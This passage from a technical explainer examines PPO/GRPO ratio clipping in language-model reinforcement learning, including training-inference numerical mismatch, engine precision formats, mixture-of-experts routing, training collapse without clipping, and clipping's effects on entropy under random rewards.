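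Raising the upper edge from 1.2 to 1.28 makes little difference in a single batch, since a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. But the clip range resets with every new batch of rollouts. If the token's probability rose exactly to the edge each time, it would take 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with an edge of 1.2, and 16 with 1.28.

Xi and colleagues found that raising only the upper edge of the clip range improved performance and stopped entropy from falling, while lowering only the lower edge hurt performance and made entropy collapse faster. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that clipping at the upper edge reduces entropy and clipping at the lower edge increases it.

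The best upper edge depends on the setup. Skywork's developers tried three higher values in the setup with four minibatches, where entropy had collapsed at 1.2. Edges of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented the early collapse and improved test scores. At *DAPO*'s value of 1.28, entropy rose sharply and scores didn't improve.

### Does a wider range mean fewer clipped tokens?

For a given set of ratios, a wider clip range clips fewer tokens, but the range also affects the ratios. Suppose 0.10% of tokens have positive advantages and ratios above 1.2, including 0.06% with ratios above 1.28. Raising the upper edge from 1.2 to 1.28 immediately lowers the upper-edge clip fraction from 0.10% to 0.06%. The tokens between the two edges also regain a gradient, and their updates raise the probabilities of similar tokens elsewhere in the batch, some of which can then cross the new edge. Over the longer term, a higher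 edge also tends to keep entropy up, which leaves more low-probability tokens for PPO to clip.

A wider clip range therefore doesn't guarantee that the clip fraction will fall. In the runs by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the fraction rose in all four models under DAPO's wider range and in only two of them under GRPO's narrower range. DAPO also discards groups with identical rewards, which could have contributed to the difference.

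A much wider range can almost eliminate clipping. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* compared ranges of 0.8–1.2 and 0–5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. The wider range reduced the average clip fraction from 0.04% to 0.00008%, or one token in 1.25 million. The extra masking rule in the paper's new algorithm never took effect in this run, so it can't account for the drop. Average accuracy was 47.7 with the wide range and 47.3 with the usual one, too small a difference to show that either is better.

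With 1,024 updates per set of rollouts, the run with the 0–5 range collapsed, although its clip fraction was again low. The range was so wide that it clipped few tokens, even while the ratios of tokens with negative advantages were falling far below 1.

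## How much of the ratio comes from numerical differences between engines?

A token's importance ratio can be outside the clip range before the model's weights have changed. Most training systems generate responses with one engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with identical weights, the two engines often give the same token different probabilities. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. It typically moves ratios by a few percent, but by much more for unlikely tokens in mixture-of-experts models. Whether the mismatch affects the logged clip fraction depends on which engine supplies the old probabilities.

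### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training language models, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore rounds back to 1, and so does adding it a second time. But adding the two 0.003s together first, and then adding 1, gives about 1.0078. GPU programs often keep running totals in a more precise format, but they still round the results they pass on. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that BF16's coarse rounding is the root cause of the mismatch between engines.

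A model computes many sums for each token, and the two engines organize them differently. The sampler generates a response one token at a time while serving many other requests, whereas the trainer processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. Each engine also has its own kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that even one engine can give varying results, because it may switch kernels when the number of requests in a batch changes, and the new kernel may add the same numbers in a different order.

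In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can have a large effect. A router in each expert layer scores the experts and activates the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, rounding can lead the two engines to pick different ones, and the token then passes through different weights in each engine.

Some of the measured mismatch may not come from arithmetic. Samplers can adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, for example by excluding the least likely candidates. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM didn't return the adjusted probabilities, and patched it to do so. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* adds that if software converts a response to text and back to tokens, the trainer may receive different tokens from the ones the sampler produced.

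### Splitting the ratio in two

Let $q$ be the probability the sampler gave a token when it generated the response, $p$ the trainer's probability with the same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's probability with the current weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of training from the effect of the software:

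$$\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}}_{\text{full ratio}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{p}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{p}{q}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

The update ratio starts at 1 and changes as training proceeds. The mismatch ratio, $k = p/q$, stays the same for a given token however many updates follow. If $\varepsilon$ is the trainer's log-odds for the token minus the sampler's, then

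$$k - 1 = (1-p)(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

The factor $1-p$ also helped explain why updates change the ratios of unlikely tokens most. The table shows the effect of the trainer's log-odds being a fixed 0.3 higher than the sampler's.

| Trainer's probability | Sampler's probability | Mismatch ratio | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0074 | 1.35 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.0375 | 1.33 | 0.012 |
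| 0.50 | 0.426 | 1.17 | 0.074 |
| 0.95 | 0.934 | 1.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 | 1.003 | 0.003 |

The token at 0.05 has a ratio of 1.33 before any update, which is already outside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. If its advantage is positive, PPO clips it without ever having trained on it. If its advantage is negative, PPO keeps the gradient and weights it by 1.33.

If updates on other tokens then lower the trainer's probability for this token from 0.05 to 0.048, the update ratio is 0.96 and the full ratio is 1.28. PPO still clips the token if its advantage is positive, even though training has moved its probability in the wrong direction. Mismatch can also make the full ratio understate an update. With a mismatch ratio of 0.8, the trainer could raise a token's probability by 50% before the full ratio reached 1.2.

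In their 2026 paper on trust regions, Qi and colleagues plotted the ratio against token probability for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with identical weights in both engines. The ratios varied widely among unlikely tokens, while the TV divergence was much more stable. This pattern follows from the formula. In the table, the token at 0.01 has the largest ratio but one of the smallest differences in probability.

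### How large the mismatch is

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities in one sentence. Qwen3-8B, a dense model running in BF16, generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers" in an answer to a competition math problem, using the sampler's most likely token at each step. The two engines' probabilities were almost identical for most of the words. After "states", however, the trainer assigned a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line, so using the trainer's most likely token would have ended the clause there.

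The trainer gave "that" a probability of at most 44%. If those two continuations had nearly all the probability, the sampler gave "that" at least 50%, so the mismatch ratio is at most 0.88. A ratio slightly below 0.88 would still be inside the usual clip range, even though the two engines favored different words.

Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch on a larger scale. They generated answers to 2,048 math problems with SGLang, then recomputed the probabilities of the same tokens, about 20 million of them, with Megatron. The KL divergence between the two engines' probabilities was 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B and 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. By the small-change approximation given earlier, the ratios typically differ from 1 by about 4% and 6%, respectively. In the earlier GPT-2 test, updates with OpenAI's original code spread the ratios by about 3%, so numerical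 differences can be as large as the effect of a few small updates.

The gap between the two kinds of model is wider in the tail. The share of tokens whose probabilities differed between engines by more than a factor of two was about ten times as large in the mixture-of-experts model. Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared vLLM with Hugging Face's Transformers library, both in BF16, on about 12 million tokens for each of two older models. The table gives the differences in log-odds.

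| | Dense, Qwen1.5-14B | Mixture of experts, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 95% of tokens differ by less than | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 99% of tokens differ by less than | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Share differing by more than 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest difference | 2.13 | 19.4 |

A difference of 0.3, as in the worked example, is thus ordinary in this mixture-of-experts model but unusual in the dense one. The size of the difference depended little on the token's probability, but the mismatch ratio depended heavily on it. In the mixture-of-experts model, the ratio's median distance from 1 was about 12% for tokens with a probability below 0.5, 4% for tokens between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.001% for tokens above 0.999.

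In some dense models, the two engines' probabilities for the same token can differ far more than the table suggests. On the dense model Qwen2.5-32B, Yao and colleagues found tokens with a probability of about 1 in vLLM and about 0 in FSDP. In the FP16 study, Qi and colleagues trained a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model with two frameworks. At the start of training, the sampler's probability for at least one token exceeded the trainer's by about 0.9 in one framework and by about 1.0 in the other.

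A log-odds difference of 2.13, the largest in Yu and colleagues' dense model, would lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.52, not to 0. The software therefore seems to matter as well as the architecture. Errors in how the sampler returns its probabilities could also produce extreme differences that ordinary rounding does not.

### Different experts for the same token

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routers chose different experts in the sampler and the trainer. For 94% of tokens, the choice differed in at least one layer. Yu and colleagues found that the choice differed in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers in their smaller model, and that only 8% of positions had the same experts in every layer.

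Zheng and colleagues reported in the GSPO paper that about 10% of activated experts change after each gradient update, but this change affects the update ratio instead. Their figure is a share of experts, whereas Ma and colleagues reported a share of routers and counted a router as different even if only one of its several chosen experts had changed. The share of individual experts that differed between engines must therefore have been lower than the share of routers. This suggests that one update in the GSPO run changed more expert choices than switching engines did, although the two groups used different training setups.

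The larger mismatch in mixture-of-experts models seems to come only partly from the engines choosing different experts for the same token. Yu and colleagues compared the engines' log-probabilities for a wide range of candidate next tokens. In the dense model, 0.003% differed by more than 0.5. In the mixture-of-experts model, the share was 10.4% where the engines chose different experts and 4.5% where they chose the same experts in every layer. Yu and colleagues suggest that different expert choices at earlier tokens may affect later tokens.

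Ma and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by recording the sampler's expert choices and making the trainer use the same experts for every token, a technique they call Rollout Routing Replay. This reduced the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075 and removed almost 90% of the gap between the mixture-of-experts model and the dense one. The result fits Yu and colleagues' suggestion, because replay also matches the choices at earlier tokens.

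### Which probability goes in the denominator

The logged clip fraction includes the mismatch between engines only if the denominator of the ratio is the sampler's probabilities. A trainer can instead recompute the old probabilities, using either the weights that generated the response or its own weights just before it starts training on the batch.

| Old probability | Includes engine mismatch | Includes updates between sampling and the batch | Includes updates within the batch |
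|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the sampler | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputed with the sampler's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputed just before the batch | No | No | Yes |

Zheng and colleagues describe recomputing as the usual practice because of precision differences between engines. It requires an extra pass through the model, and Qi and colleagues estimate in their trust-region paper that skipping it would save about 25% of the training compute. They also link clipping on recomputed ratios to training collapse.

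Yu and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how much the clip fraction could change depending on whether PPO uses the sampler's probabilities or recomputed ones. About 23% of the tokens in their mixture-of-experts model had a probability below 0.5. If the mismatch ratios of those tokens were normally distributed on a log scale, about a quarter of them, or 5% to 6% of all tokens, would lie outside 0.8 to 1.2. PPO would clip about half of these outlying tokens if advantages were unrelated to the mismatch. The clip fraction on the first minibatch would then be nearly 3% with the sampler's probabilities and zero with recomputed ones.

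For comparison, the GRPO run in the GSPO paper had an average clip fraction of about 0.13%. The estimate comes from an older and less certain model, so it shouldn't carry over exactly to newer ones. But it shows that changing the ratio's denominator could affect the clip fraction more than most changes to the clip range, even if the policy has moved the same distance.

GSPO is even more sensitive because its clip range is much narrower, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it could use the sampler's probabilities directly, because precision differences affect the likelihood of a whole response less than the likelihood of a single token. Random errors partly cancel when GSPO averages the log-ratios over a response. But averaging does not remove the mean of the log mismatch ratio, which over tokens drawn from the sampler is minus the KL divergence, or about −0.0015 in Ma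 and colleagues' test of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A typical response would therefore have a GSPO ratio of 0.9985 before any update. That is already below the lower edge of the clip range, so GSPO would immediately clip most responses with negative advantages. Using the sampler's probabilities would require a wider clip range or engines that match more closely.

Recomputing can also keep the mismatch from showing up in other statistics. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports a GRPO run in which the KL estimates from recomputed ratios stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over roughly the same period. In a run that used the sampler's probabilities, the KL estimates rose noticeably.

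### Does the mismatch grow during training?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that rounding error depends on how the model is changing as well as on the software. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, validation accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps, and the mismatch between the engines rose sharply at about the same time. Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the increase in mismatch. They hypothesize that large updates eventually move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects.

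The mismatch measure is the absolute difference between the two engines' total log-probabilities for each response, so it tends to grow with response length. Average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 early in training, which could have raised the measure by a factor of between two and four even if the mismatch per token stayed the same. But length alone doesn't explain the timing, because it jumped around step 100, long before the mismatch surged.

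A model trained at a tenth of the learning rate also changes less in the same number of steps, which complicates the comparison. A second experiment partly addresses this. It kept the original learning rate until step 204, then repeatedly halved it, down to a tenth of its initial value. The mismatch stayed low and training remained stable. This supports the claim that update size affects the mismatch, but it doesn't test the proposed mechanism.

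*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reaches a different conclusion after separating the numerical difference from the policy lag, which is the effect of the trainer's updates since the sampler last received new weights. With a sampler running in FP8, an 8-bit format, the numerical difference stayed at about 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token throughout training. With a BF16 sampler, it stayed below 0.001. When the sampler kept its original weights, the policy lag grew by two orders of magnitude.

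Summed over whole long responses, the FP8 error was about 8.9 nats, while the lag added about 0.7 nats per update. The lag was therefore as large as the numerical error after about 13 updates. In a run like this, most of the full ratio comes from numerical differences at first and from policy changes later.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The October runs used dense models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and lasted only 40 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw the surge around step 300. A numerical difference that stays constant for 40 steps could still grow later.

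The model's architecture may also matter. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made only one update per batch, so policy changes within a batch couldn't add to the mismatch. With an FP8 sampler and a correction for the mismatch, the KL divergence between the engines stayed stable in the dense Qwen3-8B-Base. In the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it rose gradually with both BF16 and FP8 samplers. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rise to increasingly inconsistent choices of experts.

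The mismatch can also grow in dense models when training is going wrong. In the FP16 study, it grew before the collapse in every algorithm that eventually collapsed, while it stayed bounded in stable runs. Before a collapse, some tokens had a probability near 1 in one engine and near 0 in the other.

A growing mismatch could be a symptom of failing training, a cause of it, or both. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested for a causal effect with VeXact, a sampler designed to reproduce the trainer's probabilities exactly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch, validation reward reached 0.534 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. Mismatch can therefore cause training to fail. Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate results suggest that bad updates can also increase mismatch, in which case the two could reinforce each other.

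Changes in the generated text could also account for some of the growth. If a model starts to sample unlikely tokens more often, its average mismatch ratio moves further from 1 even if the log-odds differences stay the same. Measuring those differences at several checkpoints, for tokens of similar probability, would show whether the numerical error itself had grown.

### What the remedies do to the ratios

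VeXact makes the mismatch ratio exactly 1 by using the same model code and kernels as the trainer and fixing the order of summation. The sampler's probabilities then equal the recomputed ones, so both give the same clip fraction at the same weights.

Switching from BF16 to FP16 makes rounding errors smaller. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has ten bits for the fractional part of a number instead of seven, so its values are eight times closer together near 1. In the earlier addition example, both orders would give about 1.0059 in FP16. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. Running only the sampler in FP32 also stabilized their BF16 training but made sampling nearly three times slower.

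FP8 increases the numerical differences between the engines, especially when used in the routers of mixture-of-experts models. When Qiu and colleagues used FP8 for the routers as well as the other layers, the KL divergence between the engines reached about 0.004 early in training. Keeping the routers in BF16 brought the divergence closer to the level of a full BF16 sampler, and using FP32 routers reduced it little further.

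Rollout Routing Replay mainly removes large mismatch ratios. Ma and colleagues found that it cut the number of tokens with large discrepancies by a factor of ten, to about the level of the dense model. Ordinary rounding differences remained. *Relax* (2026) reports that replay reduced the log-probability mismatch by about 38% on the same model. This is broadly consistent with Ma and colleagues' halving of the KL divergence, which corresponds to a reduction of about 30% in the typical log-ratio. The GSPO paper's Routing Replay mainly stabilizes the update ratio instead.

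Other corrections change the size of the gradient but not the ratios. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues introduced for this problem, multiplies each token's gradient by its mismatch ratio, capped at a fixed limit such as 2. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the token from the worked example has a PPO ratio of 1 before the first update, so PPO doesn't clip it, and the correction multiplies its gradient by 1.33. If PPO uses the sampler's probability as the denominator instead, the token's ratio is 1.33, and clipping removes its gradient when its advantage is positive.

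Yu and colleagues replace the fixed limit with $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This allows a weight of up to 3.2 for a token with probability 0.05 but only 1.1 for one with probability 0.95. In training logs, the metric for how often such limits apply may have a name similar to PPO's clip fraction. In Swift's *training inference mismatch* documentation, for example, `clipped_frac` is the share of samples that the mismatch correction truncates or masks.

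## If so few tokens are clipped, what happens when clipping is removed?

Removing clipping can greatly change training even when few tokens are clipped. GRPO clipped only 1.22% of tokens when training a 32-billion-parameter model on data 256 updates old, but the same training without clipping eventually collapsed. Of the other unclipped runs, some lost accuracy, some showed no visible change, and some did better for a while. The experiments suggest that stability depends on a small minority of the tokens PPO clips.

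### Removing the clip or the weight

PPO uses the importance ratio both to decide which tokens to clip and to weight the gradients of the rest. To find out whether training needs the ratio at all, Zhang and colleagues removed these two uses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a task in which the model uses basic arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses each and was used for two updates.

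Setting every weight to 1 while keeping the clipping rule made almost no difference to stability over 300 steps. Keeping the weights but removing clipping made training unstable. Clipping can only have acted on the second update of each batch. After one update, most weights would still have been close to 1, which probably explains why removing them made so little difference. A version with neither weights nor clipping, modeled on the GPG algorithm, collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both runs. A strong enough KL penalty prevented the collapse.

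Removing clipping did not destabilize Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. In a group of eight responses, each with a reward of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages when four responses are correct and triples them when only one is.

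This explanation is incomplete because the training used AdamW, which largely cancels any change in the overall size of the gradients. Dr. GRPO also changes the balance between prompts by removing the extra weight GRPO gives to those the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The comparison can't separate this effect from that of gradient size.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested removing clipping with many more updates per batch. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K, taking 32 updates from each batch of 256 responses, so the last update used responses generated 31 updates earlier. The table gives final accuracy after 80 batches for two random seeds.

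| Method | Ratio weights | Clipping | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GSPO | Yes, one per response | Yes | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| GRPO without clipping | Yes | No | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| GRPO without ratios | No | No | 48.1% | 49.1% |

A run on fresh data reached 52.6%, so reusing data did not measurably hurt the clipped runs. Removing clipping from GRPO lowered the score by an average of 5.8 points. Hou suggests that unlimited weights amplify the few tokens whose ratios have drifted furthest, which may explain why the unclipped run with weights did somewhat worse than the one without them. But the run without weights also fell 3.5 to 4.5 points short of the fresh-data result, so most of the loss must have another cause.

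### Can training collapse when there is nothing to clip?

With one update per batch, PPO never clips. When Zhang and colleagues trained GRPO this way on Countdown, the reward rose at first and then collapsed, while the policy drifted far from its starting point. In a longer run with a small KL penalty, the reward still fell to zero around step 900. Single-update training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on math problems also degraded sharply late in training. But clipped GRPO remained stable for 400 steps with 8 updates per batch and for 800 steps with 16.

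Zhang and colleagues conclude that training needs a trust region, which ratio clipping can't provide when the ratio never changes. The runs in *Unlocking the Critic* are evidence against this, since single-update runs failed much less often than runs with several updates. Part of the disagreement may come from how the papers judge failure, since *Unlocking the Critic* used entropy and Zhang and colleagues used reward. Their clipped run with 16 updates kept a reward of 0.66, but its entropy had risen to 2.21, which might have counted as a failure in *Unlocking the Critic*.

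Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, LGPO, which drops every response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86 under the current model. It doesn't compare the model with an old policy, and it kept single-update training stable. LGPO excluded 24.7% of tokens on Countdown, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clipping, but almost half of the tokens LGPO excluded had zero advantage and would have contributed no gradient anyway.

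Which responses were dropped mattered more than how many. Dropping responses at random at the same rate led to collapse within 100 steps. Dropping only the confident responses with positive advantages also led to collapse, so the confident responses with negative advantages must have contributed.

Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why confident responses are risky. Changing a token's probability from $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of at least about

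$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same change in probability therefore produces 25 times as much KL divergence for a token with probability 0.99 as for one with probability 0.5. It produces just as much for a token with probability 0.01, but PPO clips that token after a much smaller change in probability.

### A few updates can do most of the damage

In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng and colleagues removed clipping while training on stale responses, at least 256 updates old. The unclipped runs did substantially better than clipped GRPO at first, and sometimes matched training on fresh data, but later collapsed. The early gains are good evidence that the old responses still contained useful information and that clipping kept the model from using some of it.

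Zheng and colleagues blame the later collapse on variance, which grows when a few tokens with very large ratios dominate the gradient. Experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest a different cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,460 math problems it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% training accuracy. Without clipping, training collapsed. Capping the importance weights made it collapse sooner, although capping should have helped if large weights were the main problem.

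They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize the unclipped run. Masking the large falls described earlier, where a token with a negative advantage lost at least 0.5 in probability, was enough. These "bad updates" never exceeded 0.5% of the total. Masking only falls of 0.8 or more didn't prevent the collapse, so falls between 0.5 and 0.8 must have contributed to it.

The tokens in bad updates have ratios of at most 0.5, so large weights can't be causing the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest instead that heavy penalties on high-probability tokens corrupt the model's existing knowledge. Their result fits the runs in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, where the average ratio of tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply before a collapse. It also fits the LGPO experiments, where confident responses with negative advantages were harmful.

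Standard PPO clips these tokens too, but it also clips many others that may matter little for stability. In the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base described earlier, Qi and colleagues exempted unlikely tokens from clipping at both edges. When they exempted tokens with an old probability below 0.1, this covered much of what PPO would have clipped, and training reward rose substantially faster than with ordinary clipping. None of the exempted tokens could have been a "bad update", because a probability that starts below 0.1 can't fall by 0.5.

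The two experiments used different models and problems, so masking large falls might not be enough in every run. Together they suggest that the clip fraction can consist mostly of tokens that are safe to train on, with very few dangerous ones.

The choice of old probabilities also matters. When Qi and colleagues used the 0.5 mask with falls measured from the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's, training collapsed. It also collapsed with MiniRL, a PPO variant that clips on recomputed ratios. Their own algorithm, which masks tokens by estimated policy divergence, collapsed too when they switched it to recomputed probabilities.

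Recomputing removes the mismatch between engines from the comparison, so some of the harmful "falls" were probably at least partly disagreements between the sampler and the trainer. They can differ by 0.9 on a single token in a model of this size. Clipping on recomputed ratios doesn't always fail, though, since the GRPO runs that Zhang and colleagues found stable used those ratios.

### Why the two edges change entropy in opposite directions

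Clipping also affects how varied the model's output is. In the simplified softmax model of Park and colleagues, clipping at the upper edge lowers entropy and clipping at the lower edge raises it. The clearest case is training with random rewards, where positive and negative advantages are equally likely for every token and the unclipped updates cancel out on average. For one standard type of update, the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at a position is approximately

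$$\Delta H \approx c\,\big[\,p\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) - q\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is a positive number proportional to the learning rate, $p$ is the probability that the current policy chooses a token whose ratio is below the lower edge, and $q$ is the probability that it chooses one whose ratio is above the upper edge. $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of $-\log \pi$, or surprise, over those two groups of tokens. $H$ is the entropy, which is the average surprise over all tokens.

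Most tokens outside the clip range are unlikely, so they are more surprising than average and both differences are positive. Clipping at the upper edge stops unlikely tokens from gaining more probability, which would have spread out the distribution, and clipping at the lower edge stops them from losing more. The differences can be large. If entropy is 0.3 nats and the clipped tokens have a probability of 0.05, each difference is about 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7 nats, or nine times the entropy.

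Clipping's effect on entropy depends on pretraining, which concentrates probability on a few tokens. A network with random weights gives every token about the same probability, and Park and colleagues found that clipping left the entropy of such a network almost unchanged.

Their AdamW test, described earlier, measured the effect in a real model, Qwen2.5-3B, with correctness rewards. It varied only the clipping in the second update and compared entropy on the same text.

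| Clipping in the second update | Change in entropy compared with no clipping |
|---|---|
| Lower edge only | +0.0005 |
| Upper edge only | −0.0016 |
| Both edges | −0.0009 |

Clipping at the upper edge had the larger effect, so clipping at both edges lowered entropy overall. The change from one update is tiny, but it can accumulate. If 500 updates each had the same effect, entropy would fall by almost 0.5. The real total would differ because the effect changes as the policy changes.

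Removing one edge for a whole run changed entropy as expected. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems with 16 updates per batch, using Dr. GRPO's advantages. The table shows averages over four benchmarks at around step 200, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Clipping | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both edges, ε = 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
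| No lower edge | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| No upper edge | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Without the upper edge, the model solved a wider range of problems but was no more accurate on average, as one would expect if the main effect was to keep its answers varied. Removing either edge also made the results less predictable. On the MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation of average accuracy rose from 2 points to between 11 and 13, which suggests that at least one run in each group did badly.

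Qi and colleagues found the same opposition when they experimented on tokens with probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper edge for these tokens kept entropy high but didn't speed up learning much. Removing only the lower edge made the model learn much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward dropped. Removing both edges worked best.

### Does clipping explain gains from random rewards?

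*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) argues that clipping can improve a model's math accuracy even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected correctness.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favors what the model already tends to do. With random rewards, unclipped updates should cancel out on average, so a consistent change requires some asymmetry. The upper clipping limit could provide it, because a likely token can gain much more probability than an unlikely one before PPO clips it. They argue that this amplifies habits from pretraining, such as reasoning in code, which happen to help Qwen with math.

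*Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested training without clipping in two ways, by disabling it and by keeping the current and old policies identical so that no token could be clipped. According to a summary of the paper, neither version improved reliably, and the results varied between random seeds. But a few of the unclipped runs still reached high accuracy, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, so clipping can't have been necessary for every gain.

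Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model and hyperparameters and got nearly the opposite result. MATH500 accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The clip fraction never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues calculate from that average that the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The calculation compares only their sizes, not their directions. Random contributions partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, while the sum of contributions in a consistent direction grows in proportion to that number. If the unclipped contributions were random, a correction one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same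 way could match their sum after about 300 updates. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this bound.

Both sides agree that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. They derive the rise from a small effect that the formula above leaves out. In a policy with two tokens, unclipped random updates raise entropy on average if one token has a probability above about 0.82. Trained models often give one token a probability this high.

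Lower entropy doesn't explain the gains in accuracy, however. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve while entropy was rising, so a fall in entropy isn't necessary for an improvement. It isn't enough to produce one either. Park and colleagues found that random rewards with clipping lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but Shao and colleagues saw much smaller and less consistent gains outside the Qwen family.

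Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers. If $n$ of a group's $G$ responses are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct responses by an average of $n(G-n)/G$ compared with true rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation. When more than half the responses are correct, this reduction shrinks as the model improves. But true rewards would have given the correct responses a total advantage of exactly $n(G-n)/G$, so under random rewards their total advantage averages zero. The formula can therefore explain why training is steadier in stronger models, but not why they improve.

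Mao and colleagues tested how much the gains depend on the model being trained. They took two checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the later checkpoint gained 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation.

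The comparison doesn't rule out clipping, because clipping depends on the training model's probabilities and could affect the two checkpoints differently. But it shows how unreliable a few runs can be. One of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average gain went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. If results in Qwen vary even a fraction as much, two groups with a handful of runs each could easily reach opposite conclusions about clipping. The effect of clipping on entropy is well supported, but its effect on accuracy under random rewards is unresolved.

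### When is it safe to remove clipping?

The table compares runs with clipping removed or nearly removed to clipped runs in the same setup. The third column gives the clipped run's clip fraction, where available.

| Experiment | Updates per batch, or age of data | Clip fraction | Effect of removing clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Llama-7B, human feedback | 2 updates | Under 5% | Reward hardly changed |
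| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO | 2 updates | – | Unstable within 300 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, Dr. GRPO | 2 updates | – | No clear change in 300 steps |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, range of 0 to 5 | 4 updates | 0.04% | No clear change |
| Hou, GRPO | 32 updates | – | Accuracy 5.8 points lower |
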